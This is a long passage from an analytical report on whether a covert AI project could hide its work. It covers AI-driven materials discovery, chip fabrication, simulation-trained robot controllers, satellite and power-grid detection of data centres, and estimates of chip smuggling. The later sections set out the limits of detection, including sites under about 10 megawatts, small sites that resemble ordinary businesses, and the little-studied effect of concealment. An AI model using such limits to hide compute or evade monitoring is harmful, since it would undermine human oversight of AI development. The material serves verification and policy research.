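The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in a 2026 *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the system's training data and rechecked the other 40 by hand. They stood by 36 and called four inconclusive. This doesn't fully settle the dispute, because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success and its critics don't.

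GNoME's list had similar problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) picked ten of its stable crystals at random and found a known counterpart for each one's structure. More than 18,000 entries contained radioactive elements that are available only in tiny quantities. Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful, and they objected to calling any of the compounds materials before someone had shown a use for them. They considered the underlying method sound. According to Silicon Republic, a DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by all its claims.

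People outside the A-Lab team found its errors by reading the X-ray data it had published. A covert project would not get this outside review. It could make the right sample and misread it, or spend months trying to improve a material it had never made. To avoid this, it would need its own sceptical chemists, with enough standing to tell the project's leaders that a celebrated result was wrong.

### How often predictions come true

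AI can now design materials with a specified property instead of just listing stable ones. Microsoft used its MatterGen system to design a compound that would resist compression to a specified degree, and a partner laboratory made one that came within 20% of the target. But the compound came out disordered, and chemists had already made that disordered version in 1971 (Juelsholt, 2025, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*), so MatterGen had roughly predicted a useful property of a known material.

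In the most informative recent test, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). Eight formed an ordered crystal, either the predicted one or a close alternative. Three of the eight were completely new, three were already in the older literature, and two were partly known. Most of the failures were disordered crystals or mixtures of several substances.

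The databases often disagree. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one, 14 were stable according to one database and unstable according to another. Each database compares a compound only with competing compounds that someone has already calculated. The calculations also assume a temperature of absolute zero, whereas real samples form in a furnace.

Better screening could have avoided most of the failures. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that 11 of their 34 compounds passed three computer checks: the compound was stable in one leading database, a separate program predicted that disorder was unlikely, and the crystal's own vibrations would not pull it apart. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. At these rates, a project would have to try 12 unscreened compounds for a 95% chance that at least one forms, but only three that had passed the checks. Three is probably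 too optimistic, because the team worked out this combination of checks from the same 34 results.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a family chemists understand well, and another that made none of 15 in less familiar chemistry. Of two AI-guided searches among metal oxides, one produced one new crystal and the other produced two, according to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University. A covert project that would accept any new compound could work in an easy family and make very few samples, but one that needed a particular property would have less choice of family.

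AI has had quicker success improving materials that people already know how to make. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) describes an automated laboratory that searched among billions of possible recipes for tiny light-emitting crystals. Brightness is easy to measure, so the software could quickly use each result to choose what to try next. The work relied on physical experiments throughout, but twelve hours of them in one laboratory would give outsiders little to notice.

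None of this requires a conspicuous building. The Florida team used a compact furnace and ordinary X-ray instruments. The A-Lab is in a university building from 1907 and now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. Samples weigh a few grams, so even rare metals arrive in small parcels. A few materials need measurements at a large shared facility, such as a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Researchers have to apply for time there, and staff would see the sample and know who had sent it.

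### Why AI researchers are building laboratories

Ekin Dogus Cubuk worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab paper. In 2025 he and Liam Fedus, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, launched Periodic Labs with $300 million to build AI scientists and automated laboratories for them. The American Bazaar (2025) reports that the company believes language models have "exhausted" the internet as a source of training data.

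Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* quotes several reasons Fedus has given for owning laboratories. A single experiment can produce gigabytes of data that exist nowhere else. Laboratories also record their failures, which scientists seldom publish, and they let an AI act on its ideas. A covert project that relied on other people's published experiments would therefore learn far more about what worked than about what didn't.

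AI's recent success in mathematics hasn't changed Fedus's mind. In October 2026, days after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, he argued that AI should go into the laboratory next, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

Other companies are also investing in physical testing. Lila Sciences raised $235 million in September 2025 and is building laboratories to test its models' hypotheses, according to Energy Connects' *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). On December 1 Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme that will use Lila's AI and robots to look for coolants, fuels and other materials, Newsroom America (2026) reports. Orbital, another materials company, built its own laboratories to check that its candidate materials work and that it can manufacture them at scale.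 CuspAI, by contrast, has done its work entirely on computers, according to Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future*.

These companies have a commercial interest in persuading investors that laboratories are essential. Still, people who know the computer methods well have spent heavily on experiments, which is reasonable evidence that prediction alone doesn't yet produce saleable materials. Smit and Garcia, who have no such product to sell, also think that scarce data and difficult recipes limit what AI can do without chemists' knowledge (*The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, 2026). To fill one gap in the data, Ceder's team at the A-Lab is installing a furnace that will record the reactions inside it. Researchers usually know only what went into a furnace and what came out.

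Andrew Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. If he is right, a very capable AI might need far fewer laboratories than these companies are building, though it would still need to make the few samples it chose.

Outsiders already use job advertisements to infer what such companies are doing. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Periodic and Lila were advertising for people to build automated laboratories, but that the balance between AI engineers and experimentalists suggested the companies didn't really believe data was the bottleneck. Job advertisements are weak evidence for that conclusion, and a covert project could hire through a university or an existing chemical company. A secretive new laboratory is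 also weak evidence of a covert AI project, because businesses often hide their plans from competitors. Lila, for example, raised $200 million before it came out of "stealth mode" in March 2025.

### Chips

The new materials most useful to an AI project might be ones that improve its chips. Stacking memory directly on top of processors would save much of the energy that chips spend moving data, but the stack overheats. A start-up called Discovered Materials therefore tests whether AI models can find an electrical insulator that carries heat away well. In its *Material Discovery Bench*, the best of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four candidates per run that passed the computer checks. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) reports that the test produced more than 500 candidates, but that an automated check of their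 recipes rated only one plausible enough to try in a laboratory. Newer models may do better, but the shortage in this test was of plausible recipes for making the materials.

A material that works in a laboratory may still be years from use in a chip. In the 1990s chipmakers began looking for a replacement for the thin layer of silicon dioxide that insulates a transistor's gate. Chemists had known some of the candidates, hafnium compounds, for generations. Intel put them into mass production only in 2007, because the new layer had to work with the materials around it, survive the rest of the manufacturing process and be almost identical across billions of transistors.

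Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. Engineers design chips on computers and simulate them extensively before anyone makes them. Even so, a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group found that only 14% of projects needed no redesign after the first batch of chips.

Manufacturing is much harder to hide. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Each is about the size of a bus and costs roughly $200 million or more. ASML sold 44 in 2024. It delivered the first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use the technology for mass production until about 2019. According to Reuters, engineers in China have secretly built their own prototype. Older machines can also make fairly advanced chips, but they must print some layers several times, which adds cost and chances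 for error.

Owning the machines isn't enough, because making an advanced chip takes a thousand or more steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only 37% would survive. Cutting the loss at each step to one in ten thousand would raise that to 90%. Engineers find the causes of such losses largely by trial and error, and a silicon wafer takes about three months to pass through the factory. They can run many variations at once and inspect wafers along the way, but a change to an early step may not show its full effect until the end. Even with decades of experience, Intel brought its 10-nanometre chips into volume production about three years late.

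An AI that chose better trials could shorten this process, perhaps by a lot. It would still need the factory, the machines and a steady supply of very pure materials, and the companies that sell those things know who buys them.

Improving software involves none of these delays. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then in the roughly three years it takes to build a chip factory, existing chips would become able to do the work of 27 times as many. A small project would probably gain less than that, for the reasons Gundlach and colleagues found, but it wouldn't have to build anything. A covert project in a hurry would therefore have good reason to avoid chip manufacturing.

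If the project did want its own chips, it could order them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made almost 12,000 different products for more than 500 customers in 2024, so one more design under an ordinary company's name might attract little attention. But TSMC would have the complete design, the number of chips and a delivery address. A government with its own chip factories could avoid sharing these details with an outside manufacturer by running extra wafers through a publicly known plant. Outsiders would need to know the plant's true output to notice that some of the chips had gone elsewhere.

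## Robotics: simulated training and real machines

A robot needs a body and a controller, the software that turns readings from its cameras and other sensors into commands for its motors. Factories have to build the bodies, as they do chips, but developers can do much of the controller's training in simulation. The visibility of a covert robotics project therefore depends partly on how well controllers trained in simulation work in the real world.

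### The racing drone

Drone racing was a famous early success. Pilots wearing video headsets fly small four-rotor aircraft through gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flew itself and won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its fastest race time beat the best human time by half a second.

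Swift's controller, a small neural network that set the drone's thrust and rotation, was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that calculated how the drone would move. The network received rewards for getting closer to the next gate and penalties for crashing. A hundred simulated drones ran at once, and the basic training took 50 minutes on one workstation.

The controller still wasn't ready to race. At high speed the camera image blurs and the drone misjudges its position, and its equations of motion don't fully describe the air flowing around it. The team flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras tracked its exact position. They added the differences between simulation and reality to the simulator, then trained the controller further. In simulations with realistic errors, none of three rival methods could complete a lap without such measurements.

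The 50 seconds leaves out much of the real flying. The team also used flights on the same track to model the aerodynamics, and Swift flew 483 recorded laps, roughly three quarters of an hour in total, during the week of practice and racing. It had trained for only one track, and the team warned that a change in lighting could make it fail. Even so, the track would fit in a hall 30 metres square and 8 metres high, and very little of the work needed more space than that.

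*Dream to Fly* (2025) reports a later success that is less complete than it may look. Its controller learned to race a drone directly from images, but in the real-world test the drone flew using computer-generated pictures of the track. The test therefore checked how the drone moved, but not whether the controller could cope with a real camera.

### Why simulated training fails on real machines

A controller trained by trial and error comes to depend on whatever its simulator gets wrong. If the simulated floor is never slippery, the robot may learn a way of walking that works only on floors with good grip. Contact is especially hard to simulate because the forces change quickly and depend on tiny surface details that the simulator leaves out. Real sensors are noisy and slow, and real motors don't respond exactly as the equations assume. Gears loosen and batteries weaken, so a controller that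 suits a new robot may not suit the same robot a year later.

In *HuMBLE* (2026), researchers trained humanoid robots to walk in a human style. The robots could walk this way with stiff ankles in simulation, but in the real world they often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The researchers then made the simulated ground bumpy.

In this remedy, called domain randomisation, developers vary the simulated world during training, for example by changing the friction, the weight of the limbs, the delay in the motors or the lighting. If the variations are wide enough, the real world may be just another variation. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) recounts that an earlier group of racing drones needed a lot of real-world data until researchers trained a vision system entirely on unrealistic computer graphics with randomised features.

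*VLK* (2026) measured how much visual variation during training helps a walking humanoid robot. In tests where the lighting and camera position changed, a controller trained without variation succeeded 41% of the time. Varying the camera during training raised this to 48%, varying the lighting raised it to 87%, and varying both raised it to 90%. These tests also took place in simulation, so they cover only the kinds of changes that someone had thought to simulate.

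Variation makes a controller cautious even on a good floor, because it must cope with every possible one. Kaufmann's team chose not to randomise Swift's dynamics and corrected the simulator with real data instead. Variation may also fail to make up for a bad model. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomisation wasn't enough until its developers had modelled its motors better.

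A covert project could do most of its training in simulation, but its developers would still want a few robots they could risk breaking, because developers often learn what to vary in the simulation by watching a real robot fail.

### Walking with almost no real data

Simulated training has advanced furthest in walking. In 2022 researchers trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by simulating thousands of copies at once on a single graphics chip. According to He and Xu, training took under four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for rough ground, and the controllers then worked on the real robot. Two years later, another team's humanoid, Digit, walked outdoors with no real-world training. Its controller used the robot's recent movements to adjust to changing conditions as it walked.

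Walking suits simulation because the ground is usually firm, only the feet normally touch it, and engineers know roughly how heavy each part of the robot is. Other whole-body movements have also transferred to real machines. *AGILE* (2026) reports five humanoid tasks that worked, including standing up and dancing. The researchers had no motion-capture system, so they judged the real robots' movements by eye instead of measuring their accuracy.

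Much of the evidence in this field is similarly thin. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers and found that only 15 had both a properly controlled comparison and a report of how much the results varied. They found no independent replication that met their definition. Simulated training clearly works for walking, but a published success rate may not hold in another laboratory.

### Handling objects

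A robot that handles objects has to deal with shapes, weights and surfaces it may never have encountered. Cloth is harder still, because it can fold in countless ways and the camera captures only part of it. In a 2018 experiment that He and Xu describe, a robot trained only in simulation succeeded at its easiest cloth task about 90% of the time, but it folded cloth diagonally only about 40% of the time and hung it up about 47% of the time.

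Real practice used to be slow. Collecting about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, a 2022 robot controller from Google, took 13 robots and 17 months. Simulation can save much of this work. One system trained only in simulation picked up real objects in 70% of attempts, and training on 5,000 real grasps raised that to 91%. This roughly matched an earlier system trained on 580,000 real grasps, so simulation had eliminated more than 99% of the real practice.

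*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested walking and handling objects in the same task. The team scanned a real room with a smartphone and built a simulated copy. People controlled a simulated humanoid through each task 15 times, and software turned these examples into hundreds of variations. The team then tested the resulting controllers on a real Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid.

In one task the robot had to walk to a table, pick up a banana and put it in a basket. A controller trained on 100 simulated demonstrations reached the table in all 20 attempts, picked up the banana in 10 and finished the task in 7. One trained on 100 real demonstrations finished 8 times. One trained on 800 simulated demonstrations finished 12 times, and its average success rate across three tasks was 66.7%, compared with 46.7% for the controller trained on real demonstrations.

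The controllers all began as GR00T N1.7, a general robot model that Nvidia had already trained, so only the final stage of training was done without real robot data. Simulation also saved little time, since by the team's timings, collecting 100 real demonstrations of the banana task would have taken less than three hours. Simulation helped more when the researchers moved the objects or the robot's starting point. A controller that had practised these new arrangements in simulation succeeded 69% of the time, compared with only 23% for one trained on real demonstrations of the original arrangement.

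Yang and colleagues also checked whether simulation could replace the final test. The controller trained on real data succeeded 40% of the time on the real robot and 31% in the simulator. The one trained on simulated data succeeded 35% of the time on the real robot and 39% in the simulator. The simulator's success rates were roughly right, but they ranked the two controllers in the opposite order. With only 20 real attempts each, the difference on the real robot could easily be chance. A covert project could use such a simulator to discard bad controllers, but would have to test the good ones on a real machine to choose between them.

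### How performance grows with data

Companies that want one controller to do many kinds of manual tasks have been collecting data on a much larger scale. Some of it comes from people operating robots remotely, and some from people wearing cameras and sensors while they do ordinary jobs.

More data has continued to help. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested controllers on unfamiliar handling tasks after training them on different amounts of data. Success rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. Even with a hundred times as much data, the robot failed more than half the time. The comparison didn't equalise compute, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

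The American company Generalist has gone further. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of real handling data. The company found that its prediction error followed a scaling law, much as language models' losses do:

L(D) = (D<sub>c</sub>/D)<sup>α</sup>

L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the amount of general training data, and D<sub>c</sub> and α are constants fitted to each task. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage. This error differs from the robot's failure rate because a tiny mistake in a movement can be harmless or can make the robot drop a plate.

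By April 2026 Generalist had half a million hours of data, and it announced that its next model, GEN-1, needed only about one hour of robot data to learn each new task. GEN-1's general training had used no robot data, only recordings from devices that people wore. The model averaged 99% success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 had averaged 64%, and a version without the general training averaged 19%. Better methods and more compute also contributed to the improvement, and the company acknowledges that other tasks didn't reach 99%.

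In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a newer model could copy a simple task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Its success rate across ten tasks was 59%, which rose to 83% after a little training on five minutes of data per task. For some tasks the demonstration could come from a simulator, even though the model had never trained on simulated data.

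These results come from the company selling the system, and the tasks were short. But they suggest that the need for large amounts of real data is shifting from individual tasks to the general training that comes first. A covert project doesn't have to collect all of that data itself. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) points readers to two of the company's older general models, which anyone can download. The company offers its newest models through the cloud, where customers upload data to adapt a model to their robots. A covert project that used this service would give the provider a detailed record of what it was teaching its robots to do.

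Broad experience can also carry over to new machines. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that a robot folded laundry without having seen the task before, and attributes the model's flexibility to data from many robots, from people and from robots working on their own. Data from paying work helps too. Physical Intelligence says that after it added data from one partner, Weave, to a model's general training, Weave's robots missed 42% fewer grasps. This supports Reed's view that AI gets better at real work by doing it, and a hidden project would have fewer places to send its robots.

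Learned simulators might eventually reduce the need for real data. Developers train a neural network on recordings to predict what will happen after each movement, instead of writing down the laws of motion. *RoboJEPA* (2026) explains that such a network can test a controller, improve it or plan a new task. But the network itself needs training data, and the paper considers it largely an open question how robot models improve with scale, because good data is scarce. He and Xu list checking these networks against physical reality as another unsolved problem.

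### Training centres, fleets and staff

China openly advertises the buildings where it collects robot data. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that by the end of June the country had opened more than 70 training grounds, where robots repeat everyday tasks such as picking up bottles, and was planning or building over 40 more. A national plan requires each province to identify at least 20 kinds of real work for robots to practise.

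A centre in Beijing trains more than 120 models of robot in over 30 settings, according to Xinhua's *In pics* (2026). People's Daily's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre with 40 human trainers and a training area of over 3,000 square metres. A site in Cixi has 40 robots and can produce over 30,000 hours of data a year, according to People's Daily's *In pics* (2026).

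In one year, the Cixi site could therefore match the number of hours used for the best result in *GE-Act 2.0*. A covert project could do the same in one medium-sized building, with perhaps a few dozen staff. At that rate, the project would need almost 17 years to reach the half million hours that Generalist had in April.

Collecting data faster takes many more people and places. In late 2025 Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours a week, which would occupy about 250 people recording for 40 hours each. It had thousands of recording devices and robots, gathered data in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and laid dedicated internet lines to carry the recordings. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video. Such an operation could hardly be secret, but its purpose might be, because the people wearing the cameras need to know that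 somebody wants recordings of their work, but not what the robots will eventually do.

Tests leave far fewer traces. The Unitree G1 humanoid is an ordinary commercial product, and Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world total. An analyst would learn little from an invoice for twenty more, and a laboratory could test them indoors, out of sight.

Reliability tests needn't take long, either. If a robot folds 300 boxes in a row without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time under those conditions. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so the test would take about an hour. Showing that the robot fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 100 hours. Neither test would show how the robot copes with an unfamiliar building or a year of wear. That would require longer trials in more places.

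Outdoor trials are more revealing. Testing large vehicles and aircraft requires space, rough ground and changing weather, and neighbours can film the tests. A video of a robot crossing rubble gives some evidence of how good its controller is, unlike a photograph of a biology laboratory, which shows almost nothing about the AI that designed the molecules inside. But companies regularly publish videos of impressive robots, so someone who filmed a covert project's robot might assume it belonged to an ordinary company.

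Mass production would leave the most traces. Ten thousand humanoid robots would equal more than two thirds of China's humanoid shipments in 2025. If each had 29 powered joints, as the G1 does without counting its hands, they would need about 290,000 joint motors, along with batteries, cameras and gears. Suppliers would notice orders of that size, and someone would have to assemble, store and repair the robots.

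### A controller before a workforce

A covert project could have a capable controller long before it had many robots to run it on. The controllers that Yang's team trained ran on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games. Copying a controller takes minutes, far less time than building a new factory. Outsiders watching for robot production might see nothing unusual until years after the controller was finished.

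The controller would be most trustworthy for walking and for short tasks in familiar surroundings. Longer jobs are more likely to fail. If a robot performs each of 50 steps correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, it will finish only about 60% of its jobs. Robots can often correct their mistakes, but even good commercial systems need help. Physical Intelligence reports that robots using one of its models packed orders in a customer's warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. A project that had tested its controller in one hall could not reliably estimate how many people it would need to supervise 10,000 robots in different places.

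The delay between developing a new controller and having a robot workforce that runs it could also shrink. As ordinary businesses buy more robots, a government or manufacturer could install the controller on machines already at work, if their sensors and motors suited it. Making those machines would have left all the usual traces of production, but years earlier and as part of ordinary commerce. An inspector would then have to determine what software each robot was running, which is much harder than counting robots.

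## Finding hidden data centres and chips

Compute is the main trace of a project that works entirely on computers, because somebody has to buy, house, power and cool the chips. Outsiders can search for the buildings that hold the chips or track the chips from the factory to wherever they end up.

### How small a data centre can outsiders see?

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Ten thousand H100s and the equipment around them draw about 10 megawatts continuously, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, describes cooling equipment as the feature that best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. The paper assesses how visible this equipment would be at data centres of three sizes if the owners were not trying to hide it.

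A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would normally have tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which small buildings rarely have. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite photograph. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel. One with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units would look like the ones on 43% of American commercial buildings.

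| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled machines on the roof or beside the building | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 study that probably missed many Chinese and private corporate sites. They also cover only known data centres. A team of analysts could examine 1,325 known sites one by one, but a covert project is unlikely to be among them.

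Electricity companies could look for a large load that hardly changes between day and night, since most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, smelters and paper mills have steady loads too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts would therefore be noticeable in the records, but it wouldn't show that anyone was training AI. A steady 100 kilowatts would be too small to notice among millions of ordinary customers. Foreign analysts would also need the electricity company to share its records.

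Other methods are more useful for checking a suspicion than for searching a country. Aircraft can photograph a building in much finer detail than satellites can, but they need permission to fly over it. Sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, if somebody places them nearby. Intercepting communications reveals little about a training run, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building. The American think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help.

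Koopmanschap and Barten point out that combining independent methods improves the odds of finding hidden sites. If satellites and power records each missed half of all hidden sites, and did so independently, together they would miss only a quarter. But both methods fail on small sites for the same reason, because those sites resemble ordinary businesses. Combining the methods therefore probably helps least with small sites, which are the hardest to find.

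### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

The claim that satellites can reliably find a 10-megawatt data centre rests mainly on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or not. It identified every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Four failures are too few to locate the detection limit, because a program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it does not show how well satellites would do at 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in the published research.

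If satellites can't detect sites that use less than 10 megawatts, each new generation of more efficient chips lets a project do more computing without being visible. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, or about 700 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with the 1,000 watts that Koopmanschap and Barten allow. At 700 watts, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 H100-equivalents, and one with only the newest chips could hold more.

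All of this assumes that the owners do nothing to hide the site. Concealment lowers the chance of detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They consider concealment the least studied part of the subject. The public evidence comes from data centres whose owners had no reason to hide them, so it reveals very little about how well a capable government could hide one.

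A project with 10,000 H100s, at the edge of visibility, could train a serious model, though it would probably be slow. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a recent statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including post-training. At 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s could do that much computation in about five months. Anthropic's largest models may have needed more, and the figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final runs.

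### What public records show

A large data centre needs building permits, a grid connection, contractors and a lot of money, and its owner often announces it, so searchers don't have to start with satellite images. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue the biggest sites. By mid-2026, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, it had found the buildings housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's usual unit). The other 85% aren't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources.

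Using sales records, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit would not hold if one of the known owners were cheating.

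Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a list of chip owners would show almost nothing under either developer's name.

Official paperwork can reveal a lot about planned data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report that local authorities, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, had approved 39 data centres. The plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules barred from China, about 70% of them in a single state-owned site. The approvals disclosed the location and the number and model of chips, but not whether the developers ever obtained them. A government running a covert project would presumably not publish its plans.

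A model's weights can contain evidence of the chips used to make it. Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs, compares the published weights of Chinese models with the small numerical patterns that different chips produce. It reports that six models released since April 2026 match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to sell freely to China. Earlier models from the same developers match an older generation. The patterns show which chips created the starting weights, so the same chips probably did the training, though this isn't certain. They don't show which country the chips were in, and the method works only on published weights, which a covert project would have no reason to release.

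### What smuggling reveals about lost chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules ever since. Their trade is a real-world test of how well people can track chips that someone is trying to hide.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

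To reach the estimate, Epoch AI first listed every public allegation that chips had gone missing or left the legal supply chain, mainly from indictments and newspaper investigations. Together, the allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusted for allegations that might be false, chips that might never have reached China and smuggling that nobody had noticed. The last adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, but it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The same allegations imply eight times as much smuggling if the detection rate is 10% as they do if it is 80%. The assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no direct evidence of how much chip smuggling is detected.

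The other method started with black-market sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in 2024 (perhaps 38 to 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year (anywhere from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a middleman. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the method based on the allegations.

The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are very wide. Two earlier estimates add little independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market method from the think tank too.

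Two cases account for almost 90% of the allegedly smuggled chips. In one, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. The other, which shows how hard it can be to count chips, concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and its chief executive,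 Jensen Huang, has said the company counted every one. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The dispute was still open in December 2026. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) reports that Huang repeated to the US Senate that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion from Malaysia, but acknowledged that it had blacklisted Megaspeed for suspicious activity. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that deliveries continued.

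If Nvidia is right that the chips are all there, Epoch AI's list of allegations shrinks by about 40%. Its estimate would fall by less, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Either way, Nvidia needed several attempts to find tens of thousands of its own chips, even though it was acting for the US government and dealing with one of its own customers. A worldwide search would involve thousands of owners, some of them uncooperative.

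### What procurement records add

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington that investigates illicit networks, looked for restricted chips in Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The news report *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) also describes purchases that left written records.

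The shipments are worth about 0.5% as much as the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. Records like these are good evidence that smuggling happens, and sometimes of who is buying, but they are nearly useless for estimating its scale.

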